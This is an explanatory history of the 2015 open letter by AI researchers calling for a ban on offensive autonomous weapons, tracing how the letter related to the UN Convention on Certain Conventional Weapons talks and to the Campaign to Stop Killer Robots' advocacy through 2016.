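# The 2015 AI researchers' letter and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

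## What the letter said and how the Geneva talks worked

On 28 July 2015, at an artificial intelligence (AI) conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. By then, governments had been discussing these weapons in Geneva for more than a year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In December 2016 they moved the discussions from informal meetings to a formal working group. Whether the letter contributed to that step depends on what the signatories asked for and what the Geneva talks could decide.

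### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty with general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, which states can join one by one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any member state may propose a new one. The members meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) puts the membership at 123 states.

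The CCW works by consensus, so in practice a single government can stop a decision or strike a sentence from a report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a clear majority at the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no fixed legal status.

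Human Rights Watch (2022) lists reliance on consensus as one of four reasons the CCW is unlikely to produce a treaty on these weapons. But the consensus rule helps keep the big military powers in the talks. In Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, published in August 2026, a former member of the American delegation warned that some states would probably not follow the talks to another forum. Canada and Norway were dissatisfied with how the CCW dealt with landmines and cluster munitions, so they led negotiations outside it that produced treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

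### Discussing, reporting, negotiating

A CCW meeting's mandate, a sentence or two in which the members state its purpose, determines how much it can achieve. An informal meeting of experts has the weakest kind of mandate. Invited speakers give presentations over four or five days and delegates respond. The 2016 meeting's mandate, as reproduced by UNODA, was to "discuss further the questions" that autonomous weapons raise. The meeting could also recommend further work to the Review Conference, but only by consensus. The chair wrote a report afterwards in a personal capacity, so its contents committed nobody.

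A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a formal body open to every member state. Despite its name, most participants are ordinary government delegations. The group adopts its report by consensus, so all participating states have agreed to the conclusions, but these are not legally binding.

To negotiate a treaty, the members have to give some body a negotiating mandate, an instruction to produce the text of an agreement. The GGE on autonomous weapons has never had one. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and Minor and Moyes (2025) pointed out in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons* that this gave states no authority to negotiate a legal instrument. That lack of authority explains the fight over a single verb in November 2026. It also means that the creation of the GGE in 2016 raised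 the subject's standing but was still a long way from a ban.

### The blinding laser precedent

States have used the CCW to ban a new weapon before. Protocol IV, adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It is the usual example of a preemptive ban, one that states agree to before anyone fields the weapon.

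Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, described how the protocol on blinding lasers came about in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In 1986 most governments considered such lasers science fiction. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to establish the technical and medical facts, and a Group of Governmental Experts preparing a Review Conference on landmines later gave the subject a few sessions. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the consensus rule its opposition could have blocked the protocol. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser systems in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July, and on 1 September the Pentagon announced that it supported negotiations. States adopted the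 protocol six weeks later.

So outside pressure did work, but an important part of it worked by influencing the government that stood in the way of the ban. The ban was preemptive only in that it came before the lasers were used in war. A Chinese company was already marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes, and an American rifle-mounted system was close to production. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the protocol does not outlaw production and that these lasers had limited military use anyway. Few defence ministries would say that autonomy has limited military use.

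### Where the letter falls in the sequence

The dates below come from UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* and from *Third UN meeting opens April 11* (2016), a briefing by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty.

- **May 2013:** The UN Human Rights Council takes up a report by Christof Heyns, the UN expert on extrajudicial executions, who calls for national moratoria on the weapons.
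- **November 2013:** CCW members agree by consensus to hold an informal meeting of experts.
- **13–16 May 2014:** First informal meeting.
- **13–17 April 2015:** Second informal meeting, with Russell among the speakers.
- **28 July 2015:** Russell and Walsh announce the letter.
- **13 November 2015:** CCW members agree to a third informal meeting.
- **11–15 April 2016:** Third informal meeting.
- **12–16 December 2016:** The Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE.

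When the letter appeared, the subject had been on the CCW's agenda for twenty months and two of the three informal meetings were over. The letter therefore could not have prompted the talks, and it could have affected only the decisions the CCW made in November 2015 or later.

### The argument, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is about four hundred words long. It opens by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

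Diplomats in Geneva speak of lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but have never agreed on a final definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This wording is close to the letter's, but the similarity is not evidence of borrowing, because a United States Defense Department directive had already used nearly the same phrase in 2012. States still disagree about, among other things, whether the definition should cover only lethal weapons.

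The letter then says that deployment is, practically if not legally, "feasible within years, not decades". The signatories' expertise counts most for this forecast, because AI researchers are well placed to judge what AI will soon be able to do. It counts for less in the later steps of the argument, which concern how states and armed groups will behave.

The signatories spend one sentence on the familiar dispute over whether robots would make war better or worse, noting that machines spare the owner's soldiers but also make it easier to go to war. For them, the key question is whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They write that a race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead, but offer no separate argument for this. They expect autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare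 raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply. The signatories expect the weapons to then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could get them. They consider the weapons ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

The low cost that makes these weapons frightening would also make a ban hard to enforce. A signatory largely conceded this on the day the letter was launched, in The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built*, writing that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon and that terrorists care little for UN protocols. The article argues that a ban would still create enough stigma to restrain regular armies, and that small groups would have to build the weapons themselves because nobody would be selling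 them. Another signatory, Mark Gubrud of the University of North Carolina, played down the danger from small groups, telling Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that the main threat was the stockpiles of the great powers. If Gubrud is right, a ban could be justified without the terrorist threat, but it would depend on the same governments that can veto it in the CCW.

The letter's third paragraph compares AI researchers with other scientists. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and they broadly supported the treaties against them. According to the signatories, physicists likewise supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. AI researchers feel the same about AI weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits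 of AI. This is an argument from self-interest, and perhaps more believable for that reason. Signing the letter was not a pledge to avoid weapons work. Russell told the same magazine that a person could consistently work on AI weapons, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack, while arguing for a ban.

The letter ends by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control". Russell gave some idea of what "offensive" meant by noting that nobody was discussing a ban on smart anti-missile missiles, which kill no one. "Meaningful human control" is the idea that a person must keep real control over the choice of targets and each use of force, and it was already current in the debate around the Geneva talks. Article 36, a British NGO, was promoting the concept to governments. According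 to its statement *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*, the political scientist Heather Roff helped draft the letter while working with the group to develop the concept. The letter therefore seems to have taken the idea from the diplomatic debate. States have not agreed on the phrase since. Just Security reported in August 2026 that a majority wanted it as a requirement, the United States objected that it means different things to different states, and the draft under discussion used "human judgment and control" instead.

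Walsh defended the vagueness about autonomy as deliberate. He told Communications of the ACM that a looser text would leave diplomats room for the bargaining that comes at the end of any negotiation.

### Who organised it and who signed

The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), a National Public Radio report. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, helped organise it and still hosts the signatures. Walsh handled the press.

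The number of signatures rose quickly, both among AI and robotics researchers and among others. On the day of release, the Associated Press' *Say no to Skynet* (2015) reported 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015), a post by FLI's co-founder dated 29 July, put the figures at over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. By 15 January 2016, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, so researchers made up roughly one signatory in seven. FLI's page showed 34,378 signatures in May 2026, without separating the two groups. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* gives an undated count of 3,462 researchers and 18,909 others, which suggests that most of the researchers who ever signed did so in the first six months.

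Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* includes an early copy of the list, which names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton among the researchers. The names that made headlines, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, are under "other endorsers". Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, is also in that group.

### Whether it was addressed to the talks

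The signatories do not mention the CCW, the United Nations or Geneva. They do not ask for a protocol, a mandate or a meeting, or say who should enact the ban. Their closest reference to the CCW is a remark about treaties that scientists have supported. One of those treaties, on blinding lasers, is a CCW protocol, but they do not identify it as one.

From the first day, people close to the letter nevertheless presented it as an appeal to the UN. The article in The Conversation said the letter "urges the United Nations" to support a ban, but also reprinted the full text, which contains no such appeal. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from a Cambridge research centre whose co-founders had signed, called it an open letter to the United Nations. IT-Online, a South African news site, later reprinted the text as a letter released to the CCW.

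A letter of that kind came later, in August 2017. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, signed by 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies, welcomed the creation of the GGE, commended the choice of its chair and appealed directly to the treaty's members.

The 2015 letter had no addressee, so it is wrong to describe it as an appeal to the UN, although at least one of its organisers, Walsh, said at the time that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along". The distinction matters for any claim about the letter's influence, because publication alone did not make it part of the diplomatic process. Somebody had to bring it to the Geneva talks, whether a researcher speaking to delegates, a campaigner quoting it or a government citing it in a statement.

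## What Russell and Walsh told diplomats

Russell and Walsh, the two researchers who announced the letter, both argued for a ban in person at the UN. Russell spoke as an invited expert in an official CCW session, three and a half months before the letter came out. Walsh spoke after its release, at events that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside UN meetings.

### Russell's presentation in April 2015

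Ninety countries took part in the CCW's second informal meeting. The first afternoon, Monday 13 April, covered the state of the technology, with Russell, the computer scientist Andrea Omicini and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, as invited speakers. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until 2015, recalled in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that few government delegates knew the subject, and that Russell explained autonomy and patiently answered many questions.

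Russell published his own account in 2022 in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. He had to clarify what autonomy meant, judge whether the weapons were feasible and weigh the arguments for and against them. He explains autonomy with a chess program. The programmers write the code but do not choose the moves, and the program soon has to decide what to do in positions nobody has seen before. A weapon is autonomous in the same sense if it picks targets based on camera images whose content the operator could not have known at launch.

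Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), the campaign's record of the meeting, reports that Russell told delegates that defining autonomy was straightforward and should not hold up an agreement. That was optimistic. CNAS's *Postgame* (2015), from the Washington think tank where Scharre worked, reported after the meeting that states held very different views of what autonomous weapons are. The chess comparison explains what it means for a machine to choose, but a treaty also has to limit how much a machine may choose.

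The most detailed eyewitness account is in The New Atlantis (2015), an American journal. Its writer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars that co-founded the campaign, and reported with some relish that Russell had scared the diplomats. Russell said that computers could already recognise faces and a thousand categories of objects as well as humans could, and control aircraft better than humans could. With fast enough cameras, he said, they could recognise things within milliseconds. Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, reported a stronger claim, that computers were already better than humans at recognising faces and gaits. Welsh also reported Russell's caveat that this did not yet let a robot tell a combatant from a civilian.

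Russell then showed a clip of small quadcopters, controlled by algorithms, building something together. He complained that the metal humanoid in most pictures of killer robots would be slow, inaccurate and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build. A small drone cannot carry much, but a gram of explosive, shaped to focus the blast, could pierce a skull. He said the limits on such weapons would come from physics rather than AI, so delegates could perhaps count on short range and small payloads, but not on poor software.

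Russell disagreed with his allies about how soon the weapons could arrive. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace laureates had been saying within 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. He reasoned that every component already existed: cheap aircraft, the vision systems of self-driving cars, tactical software like that in video games, and munitions already in use on remotely piloted drones. A weapon is also easier to build than a self-driving car because it doesn't have to be as reliable. If it works 80 per cent of the time, an attacker can send three, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent, provided the failures are independent. The letter's forecast of "years, not decades" matched Russell's view.

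Russell's most important point for a treaty was that delegates should ask where an arms race would end, and whether anyone would want to live with the result, rather than whether the next generation of weapons could comply with the laws of war. The American and British delegations have argued that the weapons protect civilians, but that holds only if armies use them much as they use drones today. If other parties use them more often and against other targets, greater accuracy may not save anyone.

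In Russell's 2022 essay, the end point is a shipping container holding a million cheap lethal quadcopters, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Neither eyewitness account from 2015 mentions the container, so he may have added that detail later. The term "weapons of mass destruction" was in use by January 2016 at the latest, when the World Economic Forum published *Robots in war: the next weapons of mass destruction?*, an article that the campaign credits to Russell.

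He had meant to appeal to national self-interest, but he did not persuade the United States or Britain, which did not support a ban and could each block one under the consensus rule. He wrote that he was very popular afterwards with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, "but not with the Americans and British". Cuba and Pakistan already supported a ban.

### Scharre's case for asking how much autonomy

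Scharre had helped design the American policy on autonomous weapons, and his talk balanced Russell's. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he argued that autonomy would spread through armed forces as it was spreading through civilian life, so the question was how much of it to allow. He proposed dividing autonomy into three dimensions, the first being the relationship between person and machine. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, and "on the loop" if the machine does not wait but the person can still step in. This was closer to what treaty drafters need than Russell's assurance that the definition was easy, and Welsh thought it a good way to divide autonomy into parts that diplomats could define.

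Scharre also acknowledged the dangers. He wanted people involved both as a "human fuse", in case a system went wrong, and as moral agents. He pointed out that states will keep their algorithms secret, so none of them will know how an opponent's machines are programmed to react. He therefore proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" between their autonomous systems.

ICRAC asked from the floor whether such talks would do as much to legalise killer robots as to make them safe. ICRAC's speaker, writing in The New Atlantis, suspected Scharre of taking up the critics' worries in order to weaken their demand for a treaty. This is the view of an opponent who had been arguing with Scharre for months. Russell and Scharre both feared what would happen once rival powers fielded these systems. Russell thought states could still decide against having them, whereas Scharre proposed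 what to do if they did not.

A year later, Scharre's think tank, CNAS, raised a different objection in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what today's technology cannot do, since technology improves. That is a fair reply to campaigners who said that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, but it does little to weaken Russell's argument, which gets stronger as the machines get better.

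### ICRAC's question and the origin of the letter

In the discussion after the presentations, Canada asked about deterrence, Sierra Leone about keeping a human in the loop, and Britain about what to do when every choice is bad. ICRAC asked Russell for the AI community's position on the weapons. According to Wareham's summary, he answered that the community was ready to help and was forming a position on the weapons and on the call for a ban, because its reputation would suffer if it stayed silent.

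The question came from ICRAC, a founding member of the campaign with an obvious interest in the answer. Wareham does not record any government asking it. In October 2013, ICRAC had collected the signatures of more than 270 engineers, AI experts and other professionals in support of a ban (Human Rights Watch, 2015), so it knew what such a statement could look like.

According to Human Rights Watch, Russell told delegates that several professional associations were moving towards votes on a position. He does not seem to have been announcing the July letter, which was signed by individuals and had not been voted on by any association. AI researchers had also been discussing autonomous weapons before the Geneva session. In January 2015 Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch debated the weapons at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Heather Roff,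 an ICRAC member who later helped draft the letter, spoke about them at a Future of Life Institute meeting in Puerto Rico.

Russell gives his own explanation of the letter in the 2022 essay. After the Geneva meeting, he writes, it was clear to supporters of a treaty within the AI community that they "would need more than PowerPoint presentations to win this argument". The next sentence is about the launch of the letter. This is good evidence that the talks helped to prompt it, since the letter was Russell's idea. On the day of its release he was certainly thinking of the UN, because he told National Public Radio, as GBH reported, that a treaty was in the works there. (Negotiations had not begun.)

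But the essay is a recollection written seven years afterwards, and in it Russell does not mention ICRAC's question or any diplomat wanting a letter. He also traces his involvement to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for his support. He replied by suggesting a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people. So he wanted the profession to commit itself two years before he spoke in Geneva, and the meeting seems to have provided the occasion for the letter.

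### Walsh in New York, October 2015

Walsh first appeared at the UN on 20 October 2015, in the month when the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, holds its annual session. UNSW, the university where Walsh taught, headlined its announcement "UNSW expert addresses UN on killer robot threat", but explained in the text that the campaign had invited Walsh to address a side event, a briefing held alongside the official meeting and not part of it.

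At a press conference that morning in a church building on First Avenue, Walsh told reporters that people always brought up the Terminator, but that "it's not really Terminator that we're worried about at the moment". *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015) reports that the speakers warned instead of cheap drones and "stupid AI" that behaves unpredictably in the real world. The emphasis was different in Russell's talk, where the machines were frightening because they worked so well. Walsh came closer to Russell's point when he told the Australian Financial Review that it would take very little to replace the person who controls a Predator drone with a computer.

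Walsh hoped to persuade member states to back a complete ban. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Briefing* (2015) told journalists to expect no formal decision or resolution on autonomous weapons at that First Committee session, and to watch the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November instead. The timing was good, since diplomats had three and a half weeks to think about a ban before then. However, Walsh's quoted remarks were made to the press, and they don't show which delegates listened at the side event or what they took from it.

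### Russell and Kane at Davos, January 2016

Russell's next prominent audience was at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2016. He shared a panel with Angela Kane, who had by then left the UN; the robot ethics expert Alan Winfield; and Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, all four wanted a binding agreement against weapons outside human control. Kane called the pace of the CCW talks "glacial" and urged the United States to take the lead. Russell said the next 18 months to two years would be critical for starting negotiations.

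Russell also asked whether the machines could follow the rules of war, though he had said in Geneva that this was the wrong question. He asked how a robot would know not to shoot a pilot parachuting from a stricken plane. But he did not expect this kind of argument to succeed. Sailhan (2016) reported in *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* that Russell opposed the weapons on ethical grounds but believed that "strategic arguments will win the day", as he thought they had when the United States gave up biological weapons.

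The audience was harder to convince. In a poll, 88 per cent of those in the room said they would rather be defended by autonomous weapons than by their own sons and daughters. Carr's support was surprising from an arms manufacturer. He said that the British government shared his view that removing the human was "fundamentally wrong", but three months later its delegation in Geneva opposed a preemptive ban, arguing that it was too soon to ban something nobody could define.

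### Walsh and the invited experts in Geneva, April 2016

Walsh attended the third informal meeting as a member of the campaign's delegation. In *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'*, Walsh (2016) disclosed involvement in the letter and announced a talk "at the UN meeting" that Thursday, but the talk was at another side event. It was scheduled for 1 p.m. on 14 April at the Palais des Nations, according to the invitation in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016). Walsh spoke with Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the law professor Ian Kerr, who had also signed the letter, about how to define fully autonomous weapons.

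Wareham (2016) notes in *Report on Activities* that the chair used that day's lunch break for informal consultations on the draft recommendations to the Review Conference, which proposed a Group of Governmental Experts. Delegates working on this, the meeting's one real decision, therefore had a reason to miss Russell and Walsh.

Walsh's article responded to Australian officials, who had said that states would have to define any limit on autonomy, put it into practice and verify compliance. Walsh replied that almost no banned weapon has a compliance regime. Nobody inspects for blinding lasers or landmines, and the protocol on blinding lasers does not specify a wavelength or a power. He concluded that states could require "meaningful" human control and leave the exact definition to a consensus that would "undoubtably emerge".

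The first half of this is persuasive, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, is a large exception. The second half is less convincing now, because states were still arguing over the phrase ten years later. It also overlooks that an inspector can examine a laser, whereas the same drone may or may not be under human control, depending on its software.

Walsh is not known to have appeared in an official session in New York or Geneva. Wareham names five campaign members who addressed the 2016 plenary as invited experts, including Roff but not Walsh. Roff spoke on the Monday. She surveyed current military technology and gave examples of weapons that already had autonomy in critical functions, which in this debate are selecting and attacking targets.

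The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, also of ICRAC, spoke the next morning, in the session on definitions. She proposed to define the weapons as robotic systems in which a machine controls the identification and selection of human targets and the start of violence. She objected to delegating those functions in a way that "precludes human control". Her definition limited the problem to weapons aimed at people and excluded other uses of autonomy. Ten countries gave detailed definitions of their own in the same session, so her proposal at least addressed a question that delegates were working on.

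Signatories could also speak from the floor. Noel Sharkey, ICRAC's chair, used the Monday discussion to correct myths about AI and machine learning. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* names him among the researchers who signed the letter. Sharkey had already addressed the CCW in 2014, and Roff had been an invited speaker in April 2015, the day after Russell, so the letter should not be credited with getting them into the room.

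### Russell before the Review Conference

Russell spoke at another campaign side event at the UN in New York on 14 October 2016, two months before the Review Conference. According to UNODA's summary, he compared autonomous weapons to chess programs, as he did in his later essay, and warned that some states would prefer them because they cost much less than a trained army. He called for a ban like those on biological and chemical weapons.

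Tehmina Janjua, the Pakistani ambassador who was to preside over the Review Conference, introduced the event. But Pakistan already supported a ban, having been the first country to call for one, well before the letter.

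## How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the letter

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ran the UN side events where Russell and Walsh spoke after July 2015. It also addressed governments in its own name several times a year and could choose each time whether to mention the letter.

### A seat but no vote

Seven non-governmental organisations agreed in New York on 19 October 2012 to form the campaign, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), and launched it publicly the following April. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and the campaign was modelled on the coalitions behind those treaties. By October 2015 it had more than 55 member organisations.

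The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. A ban on development could worry researchers, since much of the same software has civilian uses. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose (2015) said the campaign wanted to prohibit only research that has no other use or that is explicitly meant for such weapons. The campaign did not oppose military robots in general.

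Governments make the decisions in the CCW, but campaigners attend meetings, speak in the plenary, hand out papers and hold lunchtime briefings. Wareham reports that 50 campaigners attended the April 2015 meeting and held bilateral talks with delegates from most of the participating countries. All 18 experts at the first meeting had been men, so the campaign gave the German chair an eight-page list of women who could speak, and in 2015 ten of the 30 speakers were women. But campaigners had to leave an informal consultation in November 2015 because Britain objected to their presence, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016).

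### Courting AI researchers

In January 2015, six months before the letter, campaigners spoke at three conferences that AI researchers or technology executives attended. The first was the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, where Heather Roff of ICRAC gave an invited talk on autonomous weapons. After the meeting, the institute published a different open letter, on making AI "robust and beneficial", with a 12-page list of research questions that Russell helped draft. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) pointed out that one of these questions was how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons. So people behind the July letter were already interested in the subject and using the campaign's vocabulary, though it is impossible to tell how much Roff influenced this.

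Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, argued for a ban at Davos on 22 January. A week later, in Austin, Texas, Steve Goose debated the roboticist Ronald Arkin at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Goose urged the audience to consider signing ICRAC's 2013 statement and suggested that the AAAI issue one of its own, which "would be extremely influential". He admitted that many in the audience probably thought the technical problems could be overcome. He also warned of a robotic arms race and of the weapons reaching repressive governments and armed groups. The letter included the same warnings six months later, but these were common arguments, so the overlap is not evidence of borrowing.

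The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in its review of the year, *2015* (2015), that the January talks and other initiatives "helped pave the way" for the letter. This is plausible, mainly because of Roff, who went on to help draft it. In June the Future of Life Institute also awarded a grant to Roff and Article 36, one of the campaign's founders, to study meaningful human control, according to the campaign's *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

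The Austin speech is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence, because Goose wanted a statement from a professional association and the letter came from individuals. The campaign could have made a stronger case by citing Human Rights Watch's February 2013 email to Russell, who dates his involvement from it. Even if the campaign helped pave the way for the letter, Russell, Walsh and the institute organised it.

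### Experts, celebrities and the press

The campaign already had plenty of supporters in January 2015. Goose's list in Austin included about two dozen Nobel Peace laureates, more than 70 faith leaders, the European Parliament and one robotics company, Clearpath. But the campaign lacked large numbers of people who built the technology, whom governments could not easily dismiss as uninformed. ICRAC had found about 270 scientists and other experts, whereas the letter attracted more than 2,800 AI experts within days, by the campaign's count. They included Demis Hassabis, 21 of his staff at Google DeepMind, and 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations.

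When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter in July 2015, it quoted the signatories as saying that AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, but they had written "most AI researchers". In its review of 2015, the campaign claimed that "the artificial intelligence (AI) community" had backed a preemptive ban, although only part of the field had signed the letter.

The campaign noted that much of the press coverage focused instead on celebrities such as Musk and Hawking. The letter's technical authority and its publicity therefore came largely from different people.

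The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 1,800 media articles about the letter. For the week-long UN meeting in April 2015, Wareham counted 100 or more articles, broadcasts and other items. Both figures are the campaign's own, and its review does not explain how it reached the 1,800 figure. Reprints could account for some of the difference. For the April 2016 meeting, Wareham counted at least 76 articles and noted separately that other outlets had republished an Associated Press story 117 times and a New York Times story 22 times. Including those reprints would nearly triple the total. If reprints inflated the letter's count to the same degree, the letter would still have received about six times as much coverage as the April 2015 meeting.

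This attention does not seem to have carried over to the talks. The count for April 2016 is no higher than for the meeting before the letter, though the two may not be strictly comparable. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, wrote for the Carnegie Council in 2018 that the letter and the other activity of 2015 "encouraged advocacy organizations". That is easy to believe, but she names nothing the campaign did differently as a result.

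### Where campaigners cited the letter

The letter did not mention the CCW, but the campaign connected the two on the day of release. In welcoming the letter, it pointed out that Russell and Roff had both addressed the April meeting, and that governments would decide on 13 November whether to continue and deepen their talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) also republished the letter's full text with a selection of notable signatories, listing Musk and Hawking alongside leading computer scientists. A week later Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, opened his Scientific American essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015) with the letter.

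The letter was much less prominent in the campaign's speech to the General Assembly's First Committee in October. Wareham (2015), in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, UN First Committee*, mentioned AI experts once, at the end of a list of groups that endorsed a ban, and did not refer to the letter. Most of the speech was about the slow pace of the CCW. The letter was more prominent at the side event on 20 October, where it was on the programme and two of the four listed speakers, Walsh and Ian Kerr, had signed it. Costa Rica, whose ambassador was there to introduce the event, called for a ban the following April, but it cited the ban on blinding lasers as the precedent, and Wareham's summary of its remarks does not mention the researchers.

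Campaigners made their most direct use of the letter at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Goose (2015) told delegates in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* that the "biggest development" since April was that more than 3,000 AI experts and roboticists had "endorsed our call for a preemptive prohibition". He repeated their forecast of "years, not decades" for emphasis. "With that in mind", he said, it was time to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Governments agreed only to another week of informal talks at that meeting, but they set up the formal group thirteen months later.

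On 13 November Wareham (2015) spoke for the whole campaign. In *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting*, she also asked for a formal group but did not mention the letter. She came closest to the researchers' concerns when she asked delegates to ensure that a ban would not inhibit useful applications of AI, a point Goose had already made in Austin. The omission probably does not mean that campaigners thought the letter unimportant, since Goose brought it up at the same meeting, but they evidently did not think the case for a formal group depended on it.

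By April 2016 the campaign was using the letter as a credential and a source. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) lists Walsh under the campaign's name, beside Wareham, and the invitation to his side event introduced him and Kerr as signatories. In its briefing paper for the April meeting, the campaign stated that the capacity to develop the weapons was expected within "years rather than decades", and cited its own post about the letter. This was a change for campaigners, because Human Rights Watch had earlier spoken of 20 to 30 years. The letter does not appear in Wareham's overview of the meeting or in her list of what the campaign did there.

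Before the Review Conference in December 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Making the Case for Action* invited all countries to join the 14 that wanted a ban. Dozens of delegates came to the campaign's briefings on 14 and 15 December, according to its *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). Afterwards, in a Human Rights Watch press release (2016), Goose called the decision to set up the formal group an important step. Looking back on the year, the campaign claimed some credit for its own diplomacy, recalling that Wareham had gone to Moscow in September to answer Russia's concerns and that Russia "relented" at the conference.

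### "Offensive" and "fully autonomous"

Goose's claim that the researchers had endorsed the campaign's call was not quite accurate. They had called for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, while the campaign wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons, whatever their purpose. Goose knew the letter's wording, and he quoted its demand in full, including "offensive", in an article for computer scientists that Human Rights Watch published later that November.

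Six months before the letter came out, Goose had also given a good reason to distrust the word. He argued in Austin that if a treaty allowed the weapons only for specific purposes, armies would acquire them and then be tempted to use them in other ways in the heat of battle. This objection applies well to a limit based on offence and defence, because an armed quadcopter that guards a base could also attack one.

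The letter's supporters replied that the exception made a ban easier for armies to accept. The article in The Conversation that launched the letter said conventional forces could still use any defensive technologies they liked. Goose's objection is much weaker if "defensive" means only machines that shoot at other machines, like Russell's anti-missile missiles, but the letter does not limit the word to that meaning.

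The two demands differed less in practice than in wording. Goose had told the AAAI that the campaign was concerned with future weapons rather than those already in service, and that negotiators settle definitions and exclusions last, so the campaign could leave the status of missile defences for later. States also disagreed about whether to exempt defensive systems. The United States said in November 2015 that the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" did not refer to them, whereas Pakistan, which wanted a ban, offered a definition in April 2016 that covered force used in "defence or offensive mode".

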